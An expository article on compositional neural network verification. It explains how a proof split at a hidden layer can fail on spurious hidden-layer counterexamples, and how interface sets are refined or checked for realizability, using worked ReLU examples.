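# Spurious hidden-layer counterexamples and interface refinement in split neural network proofs

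## How a proof about a neural network is split at a hidden layer

Neural network verification proves or refutes statements about how a trained network behaves on every input in a given range. Engineers who put networks into aircraft or cars would like such proofs because the range usually holds infinitely many inputs, and testing covers only the ones somebody tried. Present tools often cannot produce these proofs for large networks. One alternative is to cut the network at a hidden layer, prove one statement about the front part and another about the back part, and combine the two. Combining them requires a description of the values that can cross the cut. If the description includes too many values, the second proof can fail at values that no permitted input produces. Such a failure is called a spurious counterexample, and shrinking the description to remove it is called refinement.

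### Networks, properties and verifiers

A feed-forward network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A typical layer forms weighted sums of its inputs, adds constants, and applies an activation function to each result. The most convenient activation function for proofs is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The first example in Albarghouthi's textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) is a single neuron of this kind, max(0, 2x + 1). The neuron is on for an input of 3, which gives 7, and off for an input of −2, which gives 0. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers, and the numbers they produce are called activations.

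An activation pattern records which neurons in a ReLU network are on and which are off. Fixing the pattern turns each ReLU into either the identity or the constant zero, so the whole network reduces to a linear formula. The network is therefore piecewise linear, with one piece for each pattern that some input produces. Each piece is easy to analyse, but n neurons allow up to 2^n patterns.

The proof nearly always has to show that, for a chosen set X of permitted inputs and a chosen set Y of acceptable outputs, every input in X gives an output in Y. The most famous example, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025), is robustness, where X contains every input within a small distance of a reference input and Y contains the outputs that rank the same class first. Another example comes from ACAS Xu, a collection of 45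 small networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft. X might be the situations in which an intruding aircraft approaches from the left, and Y the outputs that advise a right turn.

A verifier is a program that takes the network N and the sets X and Y and searches for a violation, meaning an input x in X for which N(x) lies outside Y. It returns "proved" if it establishes that there is no such input, "violated" if it finds one, and "unknown" otherwise, for example when it runs out of time or memory. A "violated" answer comes with a counterexample, a concrete x that anyone can run through the network to see the bad output. Queries in VNN-LIB, the tools' common query language, describe the violation, so "unsatisfiable" means that the property is proved and "satisfiable" means that it is violated.

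In VNN-COMP, the annual competition for these tools, a correct proof or a correct violation earns 10 points, an unknown earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150, under the rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The organisers generally do not know in advance which properties are true. When two tools disagree, the tool that reported a violation must support it with a counterexample, which the organisers run through the network themselves. No single run can confirm a "proved" answer in the same way, so anyone who accepts that answer is trusting the tool.

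The field therefore puts great weight on soundness. A verifier is sound if it never proves a false property, and complete if it always reaches an answer, given enough time. The entrants that Ladner and colleagues describe differ on both properties. The tool nnenum is complete for ReLU networks. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal baseline, searches for a counterexample, then computes bounds on the output, and returns "unknown" if the bounds are inconclusive. It is incomplete, but its proofs are still meant to be sound. SobolBox estimates the range of outputs from samples, and its developer calls the resulting proofs "high-confidence but unsound". Two of the competition's benchmarks exist largely to catch unsound tools. SoundnessBench contains planted counterexamples that ordinary search rarely finds, and the SAT ReLU instances encode logic formulas whose answers the designers already know.

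Incomplete verifiers are fast because they use relaxation, which replaces the network's exact behaviour with simpler constraints that allow everything the network can do and some things it cannot. If all the outputs these constraints allow lie inside Y, the property is true. If some lie outside Y, the result is inconclusive, because the network may be unable to produce those outputs.

All of this treats networks as functions on real numbers, but computers run them in floating-point arithmetic, which introduces a small rounding error at each step. Manino and colleagues give the example of SoftSign, an activation function that never decreases in exact arithmetic but does decrease at some points in 32-bit arithmetic. They also point out that such discrepancies are large enough to invalidate many of verifiers' proofs. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), which formally defines the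 query language, makes the choice of arithmetic explicit. Someone writing a query can declare its variables as real numbers, and thereby accepts that the answer may be unsound for the program that actually runs.

### Why depth is a reason to split

A complete verifier must eventually treat the "on" and "off" cases separately, at least for neurons that its bounds leave undecided. Verification of piecewise-linear networks is NP-complete, as *Learning to Split* (2025) notes to motivate a better order for these case splits, and the running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Depth makes this worse because, in the worst case, each layer yields several cases and the verifier must analyze all later layers separately for each one.

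Checking the two halves of a network separately could greatly reduce the number of cases. Suppose a network has 40 undecided neurons, 20 on either side of the cut. The whole network has up to 2^40 activation patterns, about 1.1 trillion, while the two halves have up to 2^20 + 2^20 in total, about 2.1 million. The actual saving may be much smaller, or there may be none, because good verifiers already avoid most of the cases, and a loose description of the values at the cut can leave more neurons undecided in the back half than real inputs would.

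A verifier can run out of memory before it runs out of time. The fastest verifiers run on graphics processors, which have little memory, and they need more of it for every layer they analyse. Duong, Shriver and colleagues measured this in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025). They trained image classifiers of increasing depth, built from residual blocks of three convolutional layers each, and gave two leading verifiers, αβ-CROWN and NeuralSAT, ten robustness properties per network on a card with 24 GB of memory. Up to 9 blocks, both tools returned a proof or an "unknown". At 12 blocks and beyond, both ran out of memory on all ten properties, while the team's own tool, CoVeNN, which splits networks into sub-networks, still returned answers at 36 blocks.

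This limit is for one family of networks on one card. A bigger card would raise it, but probably not by enough to matter for long. The 12-block network in the same paper's main evaluation has only about 230,000 parameters but about 627,000 neurons in 38 layers, and networks in everyday use are much larger.

### The composition rule

Choose a hidden layer and call it the cut. The layers from the input to the cut form the first sub-network, N1, and the layers from the cut to the output form the second sub-network, N2, so that N(x) = N2(N1(x)). Choose also a set I of activations at the cut, the interface set. The composition rule then reads:

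> If N1(x) lies in I for every x in X, and N2(h) lies in Y for every h in I, then N(x) lies in Y for every x in X.

The proof takes two lines.

1. Let x be any input in X, and let h = N1(x). By the first premise, h lies in I.
2. By the second premise, N2(h) lies in Y. But N2(h) is N(x), so N(x) lies in Y.

The rule does not depend on ReLU or on how either premise is proved, so two different verifiers could prove the two halves, provided both are sound. With more than one cut, the same step repeats, and each interface set is the conclusion of one proof and the assumption of the next. In floating point, both premises must be about the functions the machine actually computes, and the values N1 outputs must be exactly the values N2 receives.

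Splitting a proof into parts is far older than neural network verification. Albarghouthi traces it to a 1949 paper in which Alan Turing proved a factorial program correct, with one lemma for each instruction and a final step that combines the lemmas. When the parts are components, software researchers call this assume-guarantee reasoning, since N1 has to guarantee I and N2 may assume it. In *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) proposed it for whole vehicles, in which the network is one component alongside the brakes and the controller. They saw finding suitable assumptions as the main difficulty, since in their experience it typically takes hard manual work. Choosing I poses the same difficulty within a single network.

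The two premises squeeze I from both sides. Write N1(X) for the reachable set, the activations at the cut that permitted inputs actually produce. Write S for the safe set, which holds every activation h with N2(h) in Y, whether or not any input produces it. The first premise requires I to contain the reachable set, and the second requires I to stay inside the safe set:

N1(X) ⊆ I ⊆ S

A set I that fits between the reachable activations and the safe ones exists exactly when the property is true. If some I fits, the composition rule proves the property, so no I can make both premises true when the property is false. Conversely, if the property is true, then N2(N1(x)) lies in Y for every x in X. Every reachable activation is then safe, and I = N1(X) fits. A true property therefore has a split proof at every hidden layer.

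The reachable set can consist of many pieces, up to one for each activation pattern of N1, and computing it exactly may take as much computation as solving the original problem. At the other extreme, choosing I = S makes the second premise true by definition, but the first premise then restates the original property. A useful interface set lies between the reachable set and S, and it must be simple enough to write down and give to a verifier.

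The usual choice is an interval interface, which gives each neuron at the cut its own lower and upper bound. Verifiers already compute such bounds, and most accept the resulting box as an input set. However, separate bounds cannot express relations between neurons. If an interval interface allows each of two neurons to reach its maximum, it also allows both to do so at once, even if no input has that effect.

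The language that Roy and colleagues define can name a hidden layer and constrain its activations, so it can express the first premise directly as a search for an input in X whose activations at the cut fall outside I. It cannot express the second premise this way, because in their semantics a hidden value is always the result of running the network on some input. Checking the second premise on its own requires treating N2 as a separate network whose input set is I. The verifier can then use only the information about N1 that is in I. This makes the second query smaller, but it also lets in activations that N1 never produces.

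### A network with two hidden neurons

A very small network is enough to show the problem. It has one input x, two hidden neurons and one output y:

- h1 = ReLU(x)
- h2 = ReLU(−x)
- y = h1 + h2

The permitted inputs X are the numbers from −1 to 1, and the property is that y is at most 1.5. The cut comes directly after the two hidden neurons, so N1 turns x into the pair (h1, h2) and N2 adds h1 and h2.

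| x | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

For a positive x only the first neuron is on, and for a negative x only the second, so the sum is the absolute value of x. The largest output on X is therefore 1, and the property holds with a margin of 0.5.

With h1 on the horizontal axis and h2 on the vertical axis, the reachable set is an L made of two line segments. The pair (h1, h2) moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) as x rises from 0 to 1, and from (0, 0) to (0, 1) as x falls from 0 to −1. The safe set S is everything on or below the line h1 + h2 = 1.5. The L lies well inside S, so a suitable interface set exists, as one always does when the property is true.

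An interval interface bounds h1 and h2 separately. Over the permitted inputs, each covers the whole range from 0 to 1, so the tightest bounds are 0 ≤ h1 ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ h2 ≤ 1, which describe the unit square. The square contains the L, so the first premise holds. Better bounds on the individual neurons cannot help, because every box that contains both ends of the L also contains the square.

The second premise fails because h1 + h2 is largest on the square at the corner (1, 1), where y = 2. A verifier that checks N2 on the square correctly reports a violation there, although the maximum of the whole network on X is 1.

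## What makes a hidden-layer counterexample spurious

The split proof about the two-neuron network failed at (1, 1), an activation that no input produces. That failure is not evidence against the network or, though this is easier to overlook, evidence for it.

### Realizable and spurious activations

A hidden counterexample is an activation h in the interface set I for which N2 produces an output outside Y. It is realizable if N1(x) = h for at least one permitted input x, and spurious if no such x exists. The realizability check searches X for such an input, and the status of h is unknown until the search finishes.

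Whether a hidden counterexample is spurious depends on the input set X as well as on the network. Suppose the interface set allowed both neurons to go up to 2. Then the point (1.6, 0) would be a hidden counterexample to the property that y is at most 1.5. It is spurious when X runs from −1 to 1, but not when X runs from −2 to 2, because the input 1.6 then produces it. No input produces (1, 1), so that point is spurious for any X.

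A realizable hidden counterexample refutes the property. If N1(x) = h, then N(x) = N2(h), which lies outside Y, so x is an ordinary counterexample. A spurious hidden counterexample does not determine whether the property holds. For example, the property could be tightened from "y is at most 1.5" to "y is at most 0.9", with the same network, permitted inputs and unit square as the interface set. A verifier that looks for the largest output of N2 on the square still returns (1, 1), with y = 2, and (1, 1) is still spurious. But the property is now false, because the input x = 1 produces (1, 0) at the hidden layer and an output of 1.

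Activations with h1 + h2 above 0.9 fill about 60 percent of the square. The only realizable ones lie on two pieces of the L, each 0.1 long, next to (1, 0) and (0, 1). A verifier that checks only N2 does not take x into account, so it can return any activation in the region, realizable or not. Stopping after showing that (1, 1) is spurious would miss the real violations on those two pieces.

If I contains the reachable set, the property is true exactly when every hidden counterexample in I is spurious. If the property is true, no hidden counterexample is realizable, since a realizable one would refute the property. If the property is false, some x in X violates it, and N1(x), which lies in I, is a realizable hidden counterexample. Refinement may therefore remove any number of spurious points, but it must always keep (1, 0), so it cannot complete the proof when the limit is 0.9.

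### Failures in N1 and failures in N2

The proof about N1 can also fail, in which case the verifier returns an input x in X whose activation N1(x) lies outside I. This activation is realizable because x is a real input, but x need not violate the property, since the query about N1 does not involve the network's output. The failure shows only that I is too small to contain the reachable set, so the response is to enlarge I rather than shrink it. Running x through the rest of the network is still worthwhile, since it takes only one evaluation and may reveal a real violation.

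Both failures appear if the original property, y at most 1.5, meets interval interfaces of different sizes:

| Bounds on h1 and h2 | Proof about N1 | Proof about N2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.7 | fails at x = 1, which produces (1, 0) | succeeds, largest output 1.4 |
| 0 to 0.8 | fails at x = 1, which produces (1, 0) | fails at (0.8, 0.8), output 1.6 |
| 0 to 1 | succeeds | fails at (1, 1), output 2 |

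With an upper bound of 0.7, the input x = 1 breaks the proof about N1 even though its output, 1, is acceptable, so the interface set needs to be larger. With an upper bound of 1, the set needs to exclude part of the region around (1, 1). At 0.8, both proofs fail. Any box that contains the L also contains (1, 1), so the interface set needs a different shape.

An incomplete verifier, however, can fail to prove a true bound, and then it has no counterexample to return. CoVeNN, the tool from *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, works with such failures throughout. When it cannot prove a proposed bound on an early sub-network, it loosens the bound to what the verifier established. When the proof fails on the last sub-network, it tries tighter bounds on the earlier ones. It never classifies an activation as realizable or spurious, and it returns only "unsat",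 meaning proved, or "unknown".

### Why unreachable activations are so common

The L in the running example has length 2 and area 0, while the square around it has area 1. The same thing happens in any ReLU network with n inputs and m neurons at the cut, where m is greater than n.

1. Fix an activation pattern for N1. On the inputs with that pattern N1 is a linear formula, and a linear formula turns an n-dimensional region into a set of dimension at most n.
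2. Such a set has zero volume in m-dimensional space, just as a line has no area and a flat sheet has no volume.
3. N1 has finitely many patterns, so the reachable set is a finite union of sets with zero volume, and its own volume is zero.

If each neuron's upper bound exceeds its lower bound, the box has positive volume, and a point drawn uniformly at random from it is unreachable with probability 1.

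Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, proved this for a wider class of networks, including ones with smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid. They were studying image generators, which turn a short list of random numbers into a picture made of far more numbers. They also warn that counting dimensions is not enough for functions in general, since a Peano curve is continuous and passes through every point of a square. The result holds for these networks because their layers cannot fill a higher-dimensional space in this way.

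The n that matters is the dimension of X, which can be far below the number of input neurons. The smaller steering networks in *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) take colour images of 84 by 28 pixels, or 7,056 numbers. At each camera position, however, the permitted images that the verifier has to cover vary with only one number, the strength of a disturbance such as fog. They form a line segment, so the reachable set at any later layer is at most a broken line.

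Floating-point arithmetic allows only finitely many activations, so we can count the reachable ones instead of measuring their volume. A single 32-bit input has at most 2^32 values, so it can produce at most 2^32 of the 2^64 combinations for two 32-bit neurons, or about one in 4.3 billion.

The reachable set's zero volume does not make a hidden counterexample almost certain to be spurious, because verifiers do not draw points at random. Solvers are likely to look at corners of the square, and the corner (1, 0) is reachable. An interface set can also be useful when almost all of its points are unreachable. For example, (1, 0.01) is unreachable, but N2 gives 1.01 there, well within the limit of 1.5. Unreachable activations cause harm only when they are far enough from the reachable set for N2 to produce a forbidden output. The zero-volume argument does not apply where the cut has no more neurons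 than X has dimensions, as often happens late in an image classifier, although spurious counterexamples can still occur there.

### Spurious counterexamples that come with an input

Much of the verification literature uses "spurious counterexample" for something easier to recognise. For example, *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) shrinks a network by merging neurons. For properties of the form "y is at most c", the merging ensures that the small network's output is never below the original's, so if the small network stays within the limit, the original does too.

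They first split each hidden neuron into up to four copies, so that each copy's outgoing weights all have the same sign and increasing its value either only raises or only lowers the final output. Copies of the same type in the same layer can then be merged. If increasing the neurons' values raises the output, the merged neuron takes the larger of each pair of incoming weights and the sum of each pair of outgoing weights.

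*Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (Cohen, Elboher and colleagues, 2022) gives an example small enough to check by hand. The hidden neurons are ReLU(10x) and ReLU(x), with output weights 3 and 4, so for positive x the output is 34x. Merging them leaves one neuron, ReLU(10x), with output weight 7, so the output becomes 70x. The property to verify is that the output is at most 800 for x between 20 and 21. The original network satisfies it, since its maximum output is 34 × 21 = 714. But the merged network outputs 1,400 at x = 20, so the verifier returns 20 as a counterexample. The original network outputs only 680 at x = 20, so the counterexample is spurious.

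The method of Elboher and colleagues then splits a merged neuron and tries again. It must finish if the underlying verifier does, because there are only finitely many merges to undo. In their tests on the ACAS Xu networks, the network that finally settled a property had 268.8 nodes on average, compared with 310 in the original. They were surprised that starting from the smallest possible network almost always worked better than a more careful start, even though it can take more rounds of refinement.

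Relaxations inside a solver, which often put linear bounds on each undecided ReLU, cause the same kind of false alarm. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, compute an input at which the bounds seem to allow a violation and run the real network on it. If the real output is acceptable, they use the spurious input to choose which neuron to split into its on and off cases. In their example, one neuron's incoming sum ranges from −2 to 18 and another's from −4 to 4. At the spurious input, the upper bound is off by 1.0 for the first neuron and by 2.0 for the second, so the second is the better one to split despite its narrower range.

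On the running example, a relaxation of this kind typically uses the upper bounds (1 + x)/2 for h1 and (1 − x)/2 for h2, which add up to 1 for every x. This proves the limit of 1.5, which the split proof with the unit square failed to prove. The relaxation succeeds because both bounds depend on the same x, a link that the square discards. With the limit of 0.9, the relaxation allows a violation at every x. The violation at x = 0 is spurious, because running the network on that input gives 0.

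The closest analogue to a hidden counterexample comes from a tool called CNN-Abs. Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz (2022), in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks*, disconnect some hidden neurons from the layers before them and let each one take any value within its computed bounds. In their small example, the simplified network outputs 2 when x = 1 and the free hidden value is 1, while the original network outputs 0 when x = 1. The free value behaves much like an activation in an interval interface. But the verifier also returns x, so CNN-Abs discards the hidden value and runs x through the original network.

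In each of these methods, "spurious" describes a single input, and one evaluation is enough to check whether it applies. In a split proof, the query about N2 does not contain x, so calling its answer spurious is a claim about every input in X, which no single run can establish.

### Images that no camera would take

The significance of realizability depends on the choice of X. For an image network, the simplest X lets every pixel take any value from 0 to 1, and nearly all such images look like noise. A hidden counterexample can then be realizable, and so refute the property as stated, even though no camera will record the image that produces it.

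In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) report that verification over all pixel values always ended in counterexample images that experts rejected, such as images without any texture. Those counterexamples are not spurious by the definition above, but they arise because the property covers too many inputs. Narrowing the property at the input is hard because nobody knows how to write "a road that bends to the right" as constraints on pixels.

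Cheng and colleagues instead described the real scenes at the cut. They studied a network Audi developed that turns a camera image into the next waypoint and orientation for an automated car. They cut the network close to its output and used two techniques there.

To express the condition on the road, they trained a small classifier that predicts from the activations at the cut whether the road bends to the right. People supplied the labels, and the method requires the classifier to be correct on every training image. They built an interface set by running training images from a stretch of the German A9 motorway through the front of the network and recording each neuron's lowest and highest values. Then they used a solver to check whether any activation in this set makes the classifier predict a right bend and the network output a forbidden direction.

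The resulting boxes were often too loose, so in some cases Cheng and colleagues also recorded the smallest and largest difference between each neuron and its neighbour in the layer. These bounds help when two neurons rise and fall together. For instance, if both always equal x, their difference is always 0, which rules out (1, 0). Difference bounds don't help in the running example, because h2 − h1 ranges from −1 to 1 on the L and is 0 at the spurious point (1, 1). Ruling out that point requires a bound on the sum h1 + h2.

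A set built from training images might not contain the activations that a new image produces. Cheng and colleagues therefore added a run-time monitor, a program that checks each image's activations while the car is driving and raises a warning if they fall outside the set.

On these terms they proved that the network cannot suggest steering to the far left when the road bends to the right. They could not prove that it never suggests steering straight ahead on such a bend. They suspected a limitation of the network itself, which is plausible, but a loose interface set would have led to the same failure, and they report no image to decide between the two explanations. For some other conditions, such as traffic in adjacent lanes, they could not attempt a proof because the classifier did little better than chance. The late layers had apparently lost that information because it was irrelevant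 to steering.

### What a proof with a monitor guarantees

The composition rule requires N1(x) to lie in I for every x in X, which Cheng and colleagues did not prove. The monitor changes the theorem by restricting X to images for which it raises no warning. For these images, the requirement holds by definition. The proof about N2 then implies that the network does not suggest the far left for any such image that the classifier labels a right bend. This holds even for noise or an image designed by an attacker, and it does not depend on the training images being representative.

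The theorem does not limit how many images raise a warning. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) points to the extreme case of a monitor that rejects every input, which makes the network safe but useless. A narrower interface set makes the proof about N2 easier but warnings more frequent, so such a proof means little without the warning rate on new data.

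The proof also does not cover images in which the classifier misses a right bend. If γ is the probability of such an image, Cheng and colleagues claim their guarantee only with probability 1 − γ, and only if the training images that the classifier misses are safe. With γ at 2 percent, one image in fifty could fall outside the proof without the monitor giving a warning.

A warning also does not guarantee that the system can still act safely. In the tutorial *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) note that a car keeps moving between the start of an error and its detection, so even full braking may come too late. They describe a box monitor's guarantee as purely conditional on the monitored bounds, and they complain that the field still has no rigorous way to design and validate such monitors.

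The same tutorial covers a refinement that would fix the running example. The refinement clusters the training activations and draws a box around each cluster. Positive and negative values of x give two clusters, one along each arm of the L, and a thin box fits each closely. Even if both boxes extend 0.25 beyond the data on every side, h1 + h2 never exceeds 1.5 in either, and N2 passes on both.

Sets built from data have to change as the data change. Cheng and Yan note in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* that newly encountered examples enlarge the input domain and can invalidate an earlier proof. In a split proof, if a new image's activation falls outside the old box, the options are to accept a permanent false alarm or to enlarge the box and produce a new proof about N2.

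Some later researchers no longer try to cover all the training data. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024) verifies the last part of an image classifier built on CLIP, a model that places images and texts in a common space. It builds its regions from the mean and standard deviation of each feature over images of one class, with a scale factor of 0.25, 1 or 2. The smallest of these regions probably excludes most of the images used to compute it, so a proof there applies to typical members of the class. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) object more broadly to guarantees that depend on rigid assumptions about perception errors, and propose a probabilistic guarantee that adapts to the conditions a system meets. They tested it on a synthetic model and on mountain car,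 a standard toy control problem, so its value for a real camera is still unclear.

Ghalan and colleagues define the permitted set at the input, but not as a set of pixel changes, because a set large enough to contain a night-time image also contains images no camera can form. In a driving simulator, they rendered the same view in clear and in bad conditions and permitted all blends of the two images as inputs. With X defined that way, "realizable" has an exact meaning again and the proof needs no monitor, though it covers only those blends at those camera positions. Applying the proof to real light fog also assumes that the network responds similarly to a half-strength blend. They had already rejected a mathematical model of fog for a similar reason, since its images matched the simulator's fog fairly well but the steering network reacted to them far more strongly.

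## Checking whether a real input can produce the hidden activation

When the proof about N2 fails, the verifier returns an activation h* at the cut but no input, so a realizability check has to work backwards through N1. The point check looks for an x in X with N1(x) = h*, and the region check looks for one with N1(x) in a chosen set around h*.

### Solving for the input

Suppose N1 has a single layer. Then h* shows which of its neurons are on. A neuron with a positive activation must be on, so its weighted sum equals that activation, and a neuron at zero has a weighted sum of zero or less. As Lei, Jalal and colleagues (2019), in *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time*, point out, this leaves only linear conditions on x:

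- wᵢ · x + bᵢ = h*ᵢ for each neuron with h*ᵢ > 0
- wᵢ · x + bᵢ ≤ 0 for each neuron with h*ᵢ = 0

Here wᵢ contains the weights of neuron i and bᵢ is its constant. If X is a box, its bounds are linear too, so a single linear program can determine whether any input in X produces the hidden activation. Solvers handle linear programs in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

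For the point (1, 1) in the running example, the conditions are x = 1 and −x = 1. No x satisfies both, so (1, 1) is spurious. For (1, 0), the conditions are x = 1 and −x ≤ 0, and x = 1 satisfies both.

In a deeper N1, h* determines the on and off states only in the last layer before the cut. Neurons in earlier layers may be in either state, and each combination has its own linear program. Two kinds of exact solver search through these combinations without listing them all. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which combines logic with arithmetic, treats each ReLU as a choice between z ≥ 0 with h = z and z ≤ 0 with h = 0, where z is the weighted sum and h the activation. It makes some choices, tests whether the linear constraints still have a solution, and backtracks if they do not.

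Mixed-integer programming expresses the same choice through a variable d that must be 0 or 1. If z lies between a negative bound l and a positive bound u, four inequalities describe the neuron exactly:

h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ u·d,  h ≤ z − l·(1 − d)

The constraints force h = z when d = 1, and they force h = 0 and z ≤ 0 when d = 0. In the running example, l is −1 and u is 1 for both neurons. An activation of 1 in each neuron forces its d to be 1, which again gives x = 1 and −x = 1.

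### How hard the search is

For deeper networks, the point check is NP-complete, as Lei and colleagues proved for four layers and real-valued inputs. The problem is in NP because fixing the activation pattern leaves only linear constraints, so a "yes" is easy to confirm given a correct pattern. It is as hard as any problem in NP because it can encode 3-SAT, the problem of finding true or false values that satisfy a list of three-part clauses.

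*On the Fine-Grained Hardness of Inverting Generative Models* (Duman Keles and Hegde, 2023) encodes Boolean clauses as ReLU neurons, with an input of 1 meaning true and −1 meaning false. The clause "a or b or not c" becomes the neuron ReLU(−a − b + c − 2), which outputs 1 if all three parts are false and 0 otherwise. The next layer adds the outputs of the clause neurons, so an output of 0 is realizable exactly when some assignment satisfies every clause. For real-valued inputs, extra layers force the values to −1 or 1.

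NP-completeness rules out a polynomial-time check only if P and NP differ, which is unproven, and even then it does not imply that the check must take exponential time. Duman Keles and Hegde proved exponential lower bounds, but they assumed either the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables, or a stronger version of it. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the hypothesis and therefore the stronger version, so those lower bounds are now unsupported.

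This has had no practical effect on solvers so far. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider examines a similar algorithm that OpenAI announced in October 2026. He calculates that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is far more than any computer can store.

Some networks are much easier to invert than the worst case. Lei and colleagues consider layers with random weights, each at least 2.1 times as wide as the one before. With high probability, enough neurons are on to determine the previous layer's values uniquely, so solving linear equations layer by layer recovers the input. This guarantee does not cover trained weights, and many networks get narrower towards the output. Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero, also makes inversion easier because it loses no information.

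### When an exact match is too strict

Requiring exact equality can give a correct but misleading answer. If the cut has more neurons than X has dimensions, the reachable set has zero volume, and almost any small change to a reachable activation, such as rounding, makes it unreachable.

If the output limit in the running example is lowered to 0.9, (1, 0) is a real violation. If rounding turns this point into (1, 0.000001), the point check requires x = 1 and −x = 0.000001, and correctly finds no such x. Dismissing the counterexample as a false alarm would then miss the violation at x = 1.

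Lei and colleagues therefore let each activation differ from its target by up to a tolerance ε. For one layer the problem is still a linear program:

- h*ᵢ − ε ≤ wᵢ · x + bᵢ ≤ h*ᵢ + ε for each neuron with h*ᵢ > ε
- wᵢ · x + bᵢ ≤ h*ᵢ + ε for each neuron with h*ᵢ ≤ ε

If they do not know a suitable ε, they start with a small one and increase it until a solution appears.

With the tolerance, a "no" rules out every activation within ε of h* in each coordinate, not just h*. For (1, 1) the answer is "no" for every ε below 1, because one of the two neurons is always at zero. A "yes" no longer guarantees that x violates the property, because x may produce a neighbour of h* for which N2 gives an acceptable output. Running x through the whole network shows whether x violates the property. If it does not, h* may still be realizable or spurious.

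Numerical solvers also have their own tolerances and typically accept an x that slightly violates a constraint, so a "yes" still needs to be checked by running the network on x, even when the query requires equality. Exact rational arithmetic avoids the solver's rounding errors, but it is slower, and its answers apply to the network over the real numbers rather than to the floating-point program.

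### Searching by gradient descent

Before calling an exact solver, it is often worth trying a search that takes less compute. The search starts at some x in X, measures the squared distance between N1(x) and h*, and uses the gradient to change x in the direction that reduces this distance. It repeats this, moving x back into X whenever a step takes it outside. Kindermann and Linden inverted networks by gradient descent in a 1990 paper. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) cites that paper but describes such methods as prohibitively slow.

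The search succeeds if it finds an input x for which the whole network produces a forbidden output. That x is an ordinary counterexample, however far N1(x) is from h*. Finding an x with N1(x) close to h* is not enough, because the network's output may still be acceptable.

A failed search does not prove that no real input produces the hidden activation, because gradient descent can get stuck. Suppose the limit is again 0.9, the target is (1, 0), and the search starts at x = −0.5. For negative x the squared distance is 1 + x², so small steps bring x closer to 0, where the search stalls at a distance of 1 from the target. Starting at x = 0.5 would have led to x = 1, which produces (1, 0) exactly.

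With (1, 1) as the target, the search ends at x = 1 or x = −1, also at a distance of 1. The final distance is therefore the same for a realizable target and a spurious one. Restarting from other points helps but takes time. In 2019, Lei and colleagues reported that inverting a generator for one image of a handwritten digit took several minutes on average and could need multiple restarts.

### From one activation to a region

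Even proving that h* is unreachable does little for a split proof. If the interface set excludes only (1, 1), the next query about N2 can return (0.999, 1), and this can continue indefinitely. The region check tests whether a real input can produce any activation in a set R that contains h*. If none can, refinement can remove all of R at once. If the check finds such an input x, and N2 produces a forbidden output on all of R, then x violates the property.

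This suggests taking R to be the set of all bad activations in the interface set:

B = {h in I : N2(h) lies outside Y}

But that choice restores the original verification problem. When the first premise holds, the property is true exactly when every hidden counterexample in I is spurious, so the check on B returns "yes" exactly when the property is false. The query also needs a full description of N2 to define B, so the solver has to handle the whole network again and the split doesn't reduce its work.

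A smaller R can avoid this. Running N2 on h* shows which of its neurons are on. N2 is linear on all activations with the same on/off pattern, and the conditions for keeping that pattern are also linear. Adding the condition that the output violates the same constraint as h* gives a polytope, a region with flat sides, that contains h* and only bad activations. With this polytope as R, the solver still has to describe N1 exactly but needs no case splits for N2.

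With 20 undecided neurons on each side of the cut, such a query has at most 2^20 activation patterns to consider, compared with 2^40 for the whole network. However, N2 may have up to 2^20 linear pieces, and running a separate query for each brings the total back to 2^40. The saving depends on having few pieces with bad activations or being able to rule out several pieces with one query.

In the running example, N2 only adds h1 and h2, so it has a single piece. The bad part of that piece is all of B, the triangle with corners (1, 0.5), (0.5, 1) and (1, 1). The region check searches for an x between −1 and 1 with ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) > 1.5, which is the negated property itself. No such x exists, so the check finishes the proof, but only by solving the original problem.

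The difference appears with a slightly larger N2, such as one that computes y = 2h1 + h2 − ReLU(h1 − h2). Its outputs for real inputs are the same as before, because real inputs always make h1 or h2 zero. But N2 now has two linear pieces, with y = h1 + 2h2 where h1 is larger and y = 2h1 + h2 where h2 is larger. A verifier might return (1, 0.5), where y = 2. The bad part of the piece containing this point is where h1 ≥ h2 and h1 + 2h2 > 1.5.

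For x ≥ 0, h2 is zero, so x would have to exceed 1.5. For x < 0, h1 is zero and h2 is positive, which contradicts h1 ≥ h2. No allowed input can therefore reach that region. The point (0.5, 1), where y is also 2, lies on the other piece, where h1 < h2, and needs a separate check.

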